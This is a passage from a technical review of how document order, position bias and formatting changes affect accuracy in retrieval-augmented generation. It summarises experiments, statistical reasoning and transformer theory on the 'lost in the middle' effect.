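The first of these, MaxRelevance, puts the highest-ranked passages where the reader had made best use of a gold document. For Qwen, the top result goes in fifth place, the next in first place, and then fourth, third and second. MinDistraction puts the highest-ranked passages where a distractor had done least harm. Its sequence for Qwen is third, second, fourth, first and fifth, which is close to the opposite. Accuracy in percent, using the dense retriever and the reranker, was:

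| Reader | Rank order | Reversed | Shuffled | MaxRelevance | MinDistraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No ordering strategy differed significantly from shuffling with any reader or retriever tested. The researchers conclude that position bias is real but has little effect in practice, because a favoured position increases the influence of gold documents and hard distractors alike. MaxRelevance helps when the top result is a gold document and hurts when it is a hard distractor, and these effects roughly cancel.

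As this explanation predicts, accuracy in their controlled experiments was almost the same whether both documents were in favoured positions or both were in the middle of the prompt. It was 72.9% with the gold document first and the hard distractor fifth, 73.8% with the gold document second and the distractor third, and 72.4% with the gold document fourth and the distractor third. Accuracy differed much more when only one of the two was in a favoured position. It was 76.7% with the gold document fifth and the distractor third, but 71.6% with the positions swapped. Choosing the order could therefore still raise accuracy by about 5 points, but only with knowledge of which document is which, and a retriever that ranks both highly does not provide that information.

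Cancellation explains the results fairly well for prompts with one gold document and one hard distractor. It is less clear whether it explains the realistic results, because prompts with no gold document or several would also shrink the average order effect. Looking only at prompts with exactly one gold document and no hard distractor could separate the two causes. If cancellation is the main cause, the order effect should reappear in those prompts.

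The two settings also differ less than they first appear to. The 5-point figure comes from prompts with ten passages, but the reordering test in the table used five. With five passages and no hard distractor, Qwen's controlled spread was 3.7 points, compared with a gap of 3.2 points between its best and worst strategies in the realistic test. The gaps for the three Llama models in the realistic test were 2.2, 0.7 and 1.1 points.

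Rank order, the usual default, had the lowest accuracy for the first three readers and tied for lowest with the fourth. Reversed order beat it in every comparison, including those with the other three retrieval pipelines, although by less than a tenth of a point in two of them. These comparisons share questions and readers, so they are not independent evidence, but they suggest that an order that does no better than shuffling can still do better than another order.

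### Three orders and up to 100 documents

Cao and colleagues tested longer lists. For each question, they retrieved 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 Wikipedia chunks and showed them to the model in rank order, reverse rank order or random order. When a list was too long for a model's context window, they dropped the lowest-ranked chunks.

The first version of the study, from May 2025, had 1,500 questions from three datasets. One dataset has multi-hop questions, and another has questions that require key information from several sources. The revised version has 1,891 samples and 11 models, and it reports three metrics. ROR measures stability under reordering. The second metric is how often an answer with retrieval is at least as good as the model's answer without documents, and the third is how often adding documents avoids making an answer worse. Scores were above 75% on all three.

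For right-or-wrong answers and three orders, the conversion from ROR to flip rate is linear, so it still holds after averaging over the two retrievers and the different numbers of documents. It gives these figures:

| ROR | Questions that flip | Disagreement between two orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| 0.80 | 21.2% | 14.1% |
| 0.90 | 10.6% | 7.1% |

A model that scores just above the 75% threshold could therefore switch between right and wrong answers on more than a quarter of questions. In the first version, every model scored above 80%, so each could switch on at most about 21% of questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%, which lowers that maximum to about 11%.

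All these figures include run-to-run variation and errors by the judge, a Llama model that decided whether each answer matched the reference. On a subset of 2,000 samples, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time. If reordering changes only the wording of a correct answer, the judge may accept one wording and reject the other, and the question then counts as a flip.

Results were weaker on WixQA, a set of customer-support questions with long answers. A long answer can lose one step of a procedure and keep the rest, so two orders may produce different replies without one being clearly right and the other wrong. If the judge gives partial credit, the conversion above no longer works, because an ROR of 0.75 could mean large changes on some questions or small changes on most of them.

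The first version found little difference in average accuracy between the three orders. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the documents in rank order, whereas the other models did better with the list reversed. This fits the small advantage of reversal in the Cuconasu experiment, which used only open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters as readers. A developer could therefore lose a little accuracy by reversing the list for a model that does better with rank order.

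All three orders start from the retriever's ranking. Another option is to restore chunks of the same document to their original order. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu did this in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, using a method called DOS RAG. Banerjee and colleagues cite that work as evidence that simple pipelines can match elaborate ones with the same token budget. Original order may help when, for example, one chunk begins with "she" and the previous chunk gives the name.

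### Reasoning, tool responses and draft answers

The revised study by Cao and colleagues also includes settings that disable reasoning or deliver the documents in a tool's response instead of in the user's message. The model has to call the search tool in one tool setting and can choose whether to call it in another.

ROR can change between such settings even when sensitivity to order does not. Reasoning usually changes accuracy, and accuracy limits how many questions can flip. When tool use is optional, a model can also answer from memory without calling the tool, in which case document order cannot affect its answer. A model that searches less often may therefore look more robust without being any better at reading documents. Comparing the settings only on questions where the model received the same documents in both would avoid this second problem.

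The first version tested two other changes to the procedure. In one, the model first answered without documents, then answered again with both that draft and the search results in the prompt. Robustness rose for all the models, probably because the draft gave each answer the same starting point. However, the models' best accuracy tended to fall, since a draft from memory can also anchor a model to a mistake. In the other change, the model first picked out the relevant documents and then answered from those alone. This did not improve robustness, even though related methods had worked on artificial distractors. Cao and colleagues suspect that real distractors are harder to recognise than artificial ones.

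### The gain from keeping the best answer

To show how much accuracy the flips lose, Cao and colleagues used a hypothetical "oracle" that always picks the best of several outputs. For document order, a question counts as right if the answer from any of the three orders is right. The revised study reports oracle gains of 8 and 15 points.

Much of such a gain follows from the flip rate. If the answer to a question flips between right and wrong across three orders, it is right in one or two of them, so the question's average score is 1/3 or 2/3. The oracle raises that score to 1. If a share $F$ of questions flip, the oracle's gain over the average order must therefore lie between $F/3$ and $2F/3$. At an ROR of 0.80, where 21.2% of questions flip, the oracle would gain between 7 and 14 points. The gain makes the instability more striking, but it is not separate evidence that each question has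 its own best order.

Random variation produces the same kind of gain. Suppose order has no effect, but a model answers some questions correctly only half the time. In three attempts at such a question, it will succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. If these questions make up 21% of the test, keeping the best of three outputs adds 8 points over a single attempt. Two runs of the same prompt would then disagree about 11% of the time, close to the 10.9% that Ning measured for identical prompts.

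Noise could therefore account for most or all of an 8-point gain, at least in a model as variable as the one Ning tested. For noise to produce a 15-point gain, 40% of questions would have to be coin tosses, and repeated runs would have to disagree 20% of the time. That seems unlikely for most models at temperature zero, so a 15-point gain from three orders would probably include a real effect of order. An oracle for the number of documents benefits more from chance because it can choose from up to six outputs. At Ning's level of disagreement, choosing the best of six would add nearly 11 points.

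A fairer comparison would set the best of three orders against the best of three repeated runs with a single order. Only the difference between those two gains would be due to reordering. No working system could achieve all of that improvement, because the oracle uses the reference answer to choose the best result.

### Why a stable average can hide many flips

Reordering real search results changes several things at once. It may bring a gold document closer to the question, put a strong distractor next to it, or separate two chunks that make more sense together. These changes can correct some answers and spoil others, so overall accuracy on a large set of questions may barely change.

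The significance test in the Cuconasu study indirectly indicates how many answers may have flipped between right and wrong when the documents were reordered. Qwen answered 37 more of the 1,500 questions correctly with shuffled documents than with documents in rank order. A Wilcoxon test on right-or-wrong results compares that surplus with the square root of the total number of flips, so a surplus of 37 is non-significant at the 5% level only if at least 357 answers flipped, about 24% of the total. This assumes a single test that paired all 1,500 questions. If each dataset of 500 questions was tested separately, a flip rate of about 8% could have been enough. Either way, the non-significant difference of 2.5 points is more a sign of many flips than of a model that ignores order.

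Answers can also flip when the gold document stays in the same favourable place, as they did when *Stable-RAG* kept it first and rearranged only the distractors. *Rank4Gen* (2026) took only the relevant documents from a search's top five, put them in every possible order, and gave each arrangement to several reader models. Performance varied substantially with the set of documents and their order, even though the prompts contained no distractors. With up to 120 orders, however, the best and worst results can be far apart by chance.

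### Small question sets

Because gains and losses are this close to balanced, the number of questions strongly influences what a study appears to find. *Lost in the Evidence?*, a reproduction study from May 2026, identifies the choice of questions as a major source of variation. Small sets could hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. The study repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes to find how many questions were needed for stable trends, then used those larger sets to repeat earlier experiments on position.

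A small sample can hide a real effect or exaggerate it. Suppose switching from one order to another corrects the answers to 6% of questions and spoils the answers to 4%, a net gain of 2 points. About 40% of random samples of 50 questions would show no difference or an advantage for the worse order. About a quarter would show a gain of 6 points or more, at least three times the true size. A researcher would need nearly 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point gain at the usual significance level. If twice as many answers changed but the net gain stayed the same, the number of questions needed would double.

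By that standard, the 1,500 questions in the Cuconasu experiment are enough to detect a large effect but slightly too few to detect a 2-point one. The gains of 1 or 2 points in the table could therefore be real, even though they are not statistically significant.

After testing controlled placement, *Lost in the Evidence?* also tested documents returned by a retriever and re-examined a recent industry study. It attributes the differences from that study to evaluation choices such as using too few questions and relying on language models as judges. The effects of document order and the number of documents depended strongly on retrieval quality and the choice of reader model, and conclusions from idealised prompts did not always hold for retrieved documents. These results partly support Cuconasu and colleagues, who also found that controlled experiments predicted results in real pipelines poorly,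 but do not support a general rule that order can be ignored.

### Search results in several languages

Order seems to matter more when the documents differ in how easily the model can use them. In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) searched Wikipedia in many languages at once and gave three language models the top five passages for each question. They compared four orders: the reranker's, random, English passages first, and English passages last.

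When the passages stayed in their original languages, their order affected the answers. The effect was clearest in Llama-3-8B and weaker in Command-R and GPT-4o. When an external system first translated all the passages into English, accuracy was about the same in all four orders.

Position may matter more when the passages are in different languages. If a reader model handles the English passage much better than the Finnish one, it matters more whether the English passage is in a favoured position. Translation removes much of that difference. It also raises average accuracy by 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, which leaves slightly fewer wrong answers that reordering could change. That rise is probably too small to explain the stability on its own. However, the comparison covers only average accuracy, so reordering translated passages could still make some right answers wrong and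 about as many wrong answers right.

### Recent readers with complete evidence and extra pages

Newer models may be better at ignoring the text around the evidence. If so, document order should also matter less, because much of its effect in realistic retrieval depends on competition between gold documents and distractors. Two studies from October 2026 are relevant, although neither gives a model the same documents in different orders.

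Sourati and colleagues tested nine models on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and complex pages. The models received either the gold pages alone or the top three pages from a visual retriever. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% with the gold pages and 74.9% with the retrieved ones, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.2% and 72.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, dropped much further, from 70.5% to 51.7%.

Missing evidence explains much of the loss for the newer models but not for Gemini. When the search found every gold page, leaving the extra pages as the only disadvantage, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost 1.9 to 4.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. This differs from overlooking a document in the middle of a prompt, so moving the page might not fix it.

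A prompt with three pages contains at most two distractors, so it is a mild test. Banerjee and colleagues gave models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, much longer prompts, averaging about 241,000 characters. Each prompt contained all the news articles needed to answer a question, plus 20 others, in random order. They concluded that retrieval, rather than reading, limited accuracy on these questions.

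The extra articles came from a random sample of the collection rather than from the top search results, so few of them would have been hard distractors. The test also had only 50 questions. Each prompt used a single random order, so the results average over positions but don't show how many answers would have changed in another order. The results suggest that strong recent readers can handle a good deal of surrounding text when all the evidence is present. Retrieving a missing page would probably improve their average accuracy more than better arranging the pages already found.

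## Theory and internal measurements of position bias

Experiments that move documents around a prompt measure how much position matters, but they don't explain why. Some researchers trace the U-shaped curve to the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Others trace it to the tasks that models learn in training. Different training could reduce a learned bias, but a bias caused mainly by the design should last as long as the design does.

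### How the causal mask favours early tokens

The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones, but in a single layer the final token can still attend equally to every token in the prompt. Early tokens gain their advantage when layers are stacked, because each layer mixes vectors that previous layers have already mixed.

A three-token example shows this, assuming each token spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, token 1's vector is still entirely token 1, token 2's is half token 1 and half token 2, and token 3's is one third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3. In the second layer, token 3 averages these vectors, so token 1's share of token 3's vector rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%, and token 3's own share drops to 11%. After a third layer, tokens 1, 2 and 3 make up about 79%, 18% and 4% of token 3's vector.

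Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, generalised this by counting routes. At each layer, information can stay at the same token or move to a later one, but it can never move back. The number of routes from token $j$ to token $i$ through $t+1$ layers is therefore

$$\binom{t+i-j}{i-j}.$$

With 24 layers, a token has one route to itself, 24 routes to the next token and about 447 billion to the token 19 places later. These routes do not all carry the same weight, so the count alone proves little. The proof depends on softmax, the step that turns matching scores into attention weights. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. If the scores are bounded, every visible token gets at least some small weight $\epsilon$, and the share of token $j$ in any later vector is at most

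$$C\,(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t, \qquad j > 1,$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. As layers are added, this bound shrinks to zero for every token except the first, which ends up supplying everything.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of depth in tiny networks with attention layers and a small classifier. Each network saw eight labelled items and had to return the label of the one that matched a query. The matching item appeared equally often at every position in training, yet the networks favoured early items, and this preference grew with the number of layers. They showed no U-shaped bias. The mask gives the end of the sequence no advantage, so this theoretical model predicts only a bias towards the start.

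### What position encodings add

Most transformers also encode distance. The simplest method, ALiBi, lowers the matching score between two tokens by a fixed amount $m$ for each position separating them. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which is more common in current models, rotates each pair of numbers in a token's vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on their distance.

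RoPE combines pairs that rotate slowly with pairs that rotate quickly. If two pairs point the same way before rotation, their contribution to the score is proportional to $\cos(\theta d)$, where $d$ is the distance in tokens and $\theta$ is the rotation per token. For a slow pair with $\theta$ = 1/10,000, the contribution is still 99.5% of its maximum at 1,000 tokens and 54% at 10,000. For a fast pair with $\theta$ = 1, the contribution swings between positive and negative, completing a cycle about every six tokens.

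Wu and colleagues assumed that models rely mainly on the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, which makes attention fall gently with distance. Without that assumption, the effect of distance is less predictable. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives the general form and concludes that RoPE can create a position bias without favouring either recent or early tokens. The learned vectors set each pair's starting angle, and some starting angles give the highest attention score at an intermediate distance.

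RoPE scores depend only on relative distance, but a model can still pick up a token's absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) attributes this partly to the causal mask. The tenth token divides its attention among ten tokens and the thousandth among a thousand, so the weights differ even when the scores are computed the same way.

It is tempting to explain the U shape as the mask favouring the start and distance decay favouring the end. The mathematics does not support this. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues show that influence accumulated over many layers first rises with distance and then falls, with its peak at

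$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. For $t = 24$ and $m = 0.1$, the peak is about 228 tokens before the end. In a longer prompt, that makes a hump in the middle, the opposite of a U.

### Residual connections and the last tokens

The missing part is the residual connection. A real transformer doesn't replace a token's vector at each layer but adds the output of attention to it, so the last token keeps much of its own content. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe layer $t$ as a weighted average of the two:

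$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}.$$

Here $A^{(t)}$ is the matrix of attention weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves each token unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the share given to attention. Setting $\lambda_t = 1$ removes the residual connections.

In the three-token example, suppose attention's share is 0.2. After three layers, token 3's vector is 19% token 1, 16% token 2 and 65% token 3. These weights form a slight U because the mask favors token 1 and the residual connections favor token 3, while token 2 gains little from either.

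Residual connections do not always prevent the collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, with unlimited layers, the outcome depends on the sum of the $\lambda_t$. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite, but the first token still takes over if it is infinite, as it is with any constant share above zero. Real models have a few dozen layers, so in practice the outcome depends on how far the collapse progresses in that many layers.

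To test the theory, the researchers estimated $\lambda_t$ for each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They then predicted how much each of 256 tokens would influence the next-word prediction. They measured the influence by calculating how much a tiny change in each token's input vector would change the probability of the predicted word. The distance between the predicted and measured profiles is how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The mean distance was 0.62 for predictions without residual connections, 0.60 for those with attention's share fixed at one half, and 0.09 for those with the estimated shares.

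The fit also held at 2,048 tokens, with distances between 0.04 and 0.16, but at that length a fixed share of one half did almost as well for two of the smaller ALiBi models. When influence was measured by blanking out tokens instead of calculating the effect of tiny changes, the mean distance was 0.10. The two measures of influence differed from each other by 0.06.

In a stronger test, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how influence would shift at each end of the text. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In BLOOM-7B1, for example, weakening attention lowered the influence of the first 26 tokens by 0.74 percentage points, while the predicted drop was 1.21 points.

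These results show that residual connections matter, but they don't show that the architecture alone produces the U shape. The attention shares came from trained models. The averaged attention patterns for the RoPE models did too, because removing the content would also have removed the effect of RoPE. Only the ALiBi predictions used content-free attention patterns.

The U shape is not inevitable either. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that meets their conditions but has most of its influence in the middle. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) similarly conclude that neither the mask nor residual connections alone force a U shape. In *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's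 vector, also favours recent tokens.

### The curve before training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies networks with random weights, so its analysis doesn't depend on anything learned in training. In these networks, no token matches another particularly well, so each token spreads its attention almost equally over the tokens it can see, as in the three-token example. RoPE has no systematic effect before training, because rotating random vectors gives equally random vectors.

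Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, the influence of the text at $x$ on the final token after $H$ layers is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}.$$

The average over the whole prompt is 1. With three layers, the formula becomes $(\ln 1/x)^2/2$:

| Position $x$ | $\ln 1/x$ | Influence |
|---|---|---|
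| 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Text near the start has thousands of times as much influence as text near the end. The first tenth of the prompt accounts for 60% of the total influence and the second half for about 3%.

With residual connections and a constant attention share $\alpha$, the last token keeps a share $(1-\alpha)^H$ of its own content after $H$ layers. The influence of the rest of the prompt follows a mixture of the curves for 1 to $H$ layers. For three layers and $\alpha = 0.2$, the last token keeps 51%, and the influence at the same three positions is 0.71, 0.45 and 0.39. Influence falls steadily towards the end of the prompt, then jumps at the last token.

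In a RAG prompt, that last token usually belongs to the question or the template, not to a document. By this formula, the last document would have less influence than any other. The untrained design can explain an advantage for the first document, but not GPT-3.5-Turbo's recovery when the gold document came last. Something learned in training probably spreads the last token's advantage to the text before it.

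Chowdhury compared untrained and trained versions of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on 200 texts of 2,048 tokens. The untrained model matched the formula closely, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. In the trained model, the high influence at the end had spread over the last 10–15% of the tokens. The most influential position had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times as much after it.

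Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the design's bias, but a tenfold increase suggests that training added to it. The next word in ordinary text often depends mainly on the last few words, so a model may learn to give those words more influence because that improves its predictions.

Chowdhury measured influence on the sum of the scores for all possible next tokens. Adding the same amount to every score changes this sum but not the tokens' probabilities, so some of the measured influence may have no effect on what the model writes.

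### Models trained to recall lists

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested whether training tasks alone could produce the curve. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to output only the last one to seven items.

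After training on free recall, all three models remembered nearly every item but tended to start with the first ones. After training on running span, they did best on the most recent items. Training on both tasks at once gave the two GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama-3.2 1B still recalled the lists almost perfectly, but now started from either end.

The bias towards the end follows from the running-span task, which requires recent items more often. The bias towards the start is harder to explain, because free recall requires every item equally. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that the causal mask caused it, so they trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads the list in order, also showed a bias towards the start. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, recalled all positions about equally well and started recalling from anywhere in the list.

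This supports a role for the mask, but T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways, including how it encodes position. Wu and colleagues' networks allow a cleaner comparison because only the mask changed. With RoPE, their two-layer networks learned to favour both ends, with or without a causal mask, but only when the training data favoured both ends rather than one position or none. The mask may make a bias towards the start easier to learn, but a U-shaped bias can arise without it.

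Diffusion language models are a further test because they fill in hidden words using text on both sides. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) moved the question to different places in the prompt and found that these models did best when the relevant information was near the question. The best position moved with the question rather than staying at either end of the prompt. One of the models, Dream, was initialised from the weights of an ordinary language model and still did better when the information was to the left of the hidden answer. This bias appears to be left over from its earlier training.

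### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the prompt, that draws a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the same accumulation of routes. If a mask limits each token's attention to a short window of recent text, the sink stays on the first token of the sequence, because its information still reaches every later token through intermediate ones. If all tokens can attend to a fixed opening passage, every token in that passage becomes a sink. Replacing softmax with a function that can give a weight of zero reduces the effect, as the theory predicts.

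To test whether attention sinks help models remember, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted every attention layer that contained a strong sink. Free recall worsened across the whole list, most of all for the first item. In the task that combined free recall with running span, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve, while Llama-3.2 1B lost accuracy only near the start. Performance on running span alone did not change significantly.

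Disrupting whole layers could damage other functions. However, disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only near those positions, so the first token does seem to have a special role. In a RAG prompt, though, the first token is normally part of the instructions. An attention sink there doesn't directly help the first document, and the list experiments cannot show whether it helps indirectly.

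### Measurements layer by layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each token's vector contributed to the next-word prediction at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along each text so that every word appeared at every position, which separates the effect of position from that of the words.

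In early layers, the last two words accounted for 30–40% of the total, compared with 20% if all positions contributed equally. Their share grew with depth until nearly all of it came from the final word. The first two words' share was highest in early layers, above 25% in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, and then fell. In windows of 50 words, the middle contributed less than either end.

The apparent conflict with the prediction that depth strengthens the bias towards the start arises because the two findings concern different things. Wu and colleagues trace information back to the token it came from, while Rahimi and colleagues measure which token's vector holds it at a given layer. By that layer, a fact from the first word may have moved into the last word's vector. The final layer has to show complete concentration on the last word in any case, because the model predicts the next word from that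 word's vector alone.

The profiles barely changed when the researchers scrambled the word order of a text (correlations above 0.99). They take this as evidence that the pattern comes from the model, not the text. But a trained model reflects both its design and its training, and this result cannot separate their effects.

### Influence and accuracy

These measurements of influence do not measure accuracy, as both Herasimchyk and colleagues and Chowdhury acknowledge. An average over ordinary text mostly reflects how words depend on their neighbours, whereas answering a question about who plays Jill Bigelow depends on the one page that names the actress. If that page matches the question well, the model may give it a lot of attention even in a position that usually has little influence.

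The accounts also make different predictions about larger models and further training:

| Account | Larger or deeper models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only (Wu and colleagues) | More layers strengthen the bias towards the start | Can add a bias that the data contain |
| Mask and residual connections (Herasimchyk and colleagues) | The result depends on attention's total share, not on depth alone | Changes attention's share in each layer |
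| Untrained baseline (Chowdhury) | More layers deepen the valley | Standard training leaves the valley in place |
| Recall demands (Salvatore and colleagues) | More capable models have a weaker U | Different demands produce different curves |

The prediction from the mask alone held in tiny networks but failed in full-sized ones. Influence did not collapse onto the first token even in Qwen2.5-72B, which has 80 layers. The version of the theory with residual connections describes these models much better, but it covers influence and makes no firm prediction about accuracy.

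Chowdhury's prediction holds for influence in Qwen2-0.5B and two GPT-2 models. It fits less well with the nearly flat accuracy curves of large recent models, although those curves came from tests with random distractors. Perhaps training did flatten the valley in these models, or a valley in average influence does little harm when a document clearly answers the question. Measuring both influence and accuracy in the same large model would help decide between these explanations.

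The recall account best fits the trend with scale, since Llama-3.2 1B already had a much flatter curve than the GPT-2 models. But GPT-2 Large is only slightly smaller than Llama-3.2 1B, and the two models differ in design, so size may not be the reason. It is also unknown whether ordinary training text places the same mix of demands on a model as the list tasks do.

The experiments with documents also suggest that training substantially affects position bias. Further training halved the spread of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 without changing its architecture. With hard distractors, Llama-2-7B and Mixtral favoured opposite ends of the prompt, although both have a causal mask and residual connections. Behera and colleagues almost removed the advantage of first place by switching templates, so the size of the bias does not depend only on architecture and weights.

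Theories of average influence also explain little about permutation sensitivity. Even if every position had the same average influence, a model could still change its answers when the documents are reordered, because changes in opposite directions cancel out when averaged over many texts.

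## Experiments that change markup, separators and labels

Unlike reordering, some presentation choices change the text of each document. These include whether the model receives the document as plain sentences or as HTML, and whether a date or web address comes with it.

These experiments are easier to interpret if we know whether software could turn the new version of a document back into the old one. If it could, the change removed no information, and a model that now answers wrongly has failed to use information that is still there. Wrapping the *Line of Duty* cast page in a JSON record can be reversed this way, but flattening its cast table into a list of names, as in the earlier example, cannot.

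### Five kinds of change that should not matter

Yang and colleagues built SURE to measure the effect of changes that keep a document's meaning. They took 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google, half of which Mistral-7B could answer from memory, and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each. Every prompt contained one question and one passage, so document order played no part. They altered the passages in five ways:

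- Style: a language model rewrote the passage in simpler or more formal English.
- Source: a large language model, or the reader itself, paraphrased the passage.
- Logic: the sentences appeared in reverse order, in random order or in an order that a language model chose.
- Format: the passage became JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown.
- Metadata: an HTML version gained a date (before or after the end of the model's training data) or a web address (Wikipedia or Twitter).

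The meaning checks kept 79,203 of the 100,000 original question-passage pairs for style and 98,714 for format. They also rejected any passage that contained the answer only after the change. The checks are less convincing for sentence order, since reversing a paragraph can put "she" before the name it refers to.

For passages that contained the answer, and questions that the model could also answer from memory, the results in percent were:

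| Change | Mistral-7B losses | Gains | Net | Llama-3.1-8B losses | Gains | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 8.0 | 3.5 | −4.5 | 7.0 | 4.7 | −2.3 |
| HTML | 9.3 | 3.7 | −5.6 | 11.9 | 3.7 | −8.2 |
| YAML | 4.8 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Markdown | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | +3.1 |
| Earlier date | 2.6 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Later date | 2.7 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
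| Wikipedia address | 3.8 | 3.9 | +0.1 | 2.1 | 4.4 | +2.3 |
| Twitter address | 2.7 | 3.7 | +1.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | +1.3 |

HTML lowered both models' accuracy the most. Its template also added the most text, including declarations of the page's language and character set, whereas the Markdown template added only a title line. The last four rows show the effect of adding a label to a page already in HTML, so a developer who switched from plain text to HTML with a Twitter address would still lose accuracy overall.

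Some of the HTML loss may occur because the model declines to answer more often, even when the passage contains the answer. The prompt told the model to extract an answer from the document or reply that there was none. When the passage lacked the answer, Mistral still correctly answered 11.0% of the questions it knew the answers to, presumably from memory, but this fell to 6.8% with HTML.

Yang and colleagues did not run each prompt twice, but the date rows give a rough idea of the noise. Adding a date flipped about 5% of Mistral's answers and 4% of Llama's, so chance probably flipped no more than that in the other rows. HTML flipped 13% of Mistral's answers and 16% of Llama's.

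Rewriting the passages in simpler English flipped even more of Mistral's answers (15%), but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

They also looked for a cause inside the model by measuring attention from the end of the question to the answer in the document, using 50 examples each of losses, gains and unchanged results. This attention shifted more when the result flipped (p = 0.046). They point out that it dropped in the losses, but it dropped by about 6% there and by 5% in the unchanged results. A general loss of attention to the answer therefore doesn't explain why only some answers flipped.

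### Larger models, reasoning and training

To test other models, Yang and colleagues built a smaller benchmark. For each kind of change, it contains 100 pairs on which both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had flipped. They report the robustness rate, which is 100% minus the flip rate. GPT-4o scored 89% when the change was a Twitter address, one of its weaker results. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points. Among Qwen2.5 models, robustness generally rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, then fell for most kinds of change at 72 billion.

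DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, was less robust than V3, which answers directly. R1 scored between 83.3% and 87.5% on the five families, while V3 scored between 93.6% and 96.5%. This may not contradict Li and colleagues, who found flatter position curves with thinking mode on, because the two measures differ. A reasoning model writes a long text before it answers, so small random differences have more chances to grow, and the robustness rate counts any resulting flip. R1's scores were low by similar amounts for every kind of change, as they would be if much of the loss came from variation between runs. Running the same prompt twice would have shown how much of the loss did.

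Asking Qwen2.5-72B to write notes on each document before answering also lowered robustness for four of the five families. Robustness fell from 88.6% to 66.7% for sentence order, and rose only for paraphrased documents, from 76.0% to 81.7%.

The study then trained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 30,000 examples built from cases where answers had flipped. Each question appeared once with the original passage and once with the altered one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to produce the correct answer in both cases. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to prefer the correct answer to an incorrect one. Robustness in percent was:

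| Test and model | Style | Source | Logic | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Wikipedia pairs, untrained | 10.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 94.0 |
| After SFT | 96.5 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| After DPO | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Trivia questions with web pages, untrained | 87.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 97.0 |
| After SFT | 88.5 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| After DPO | 94.5 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |

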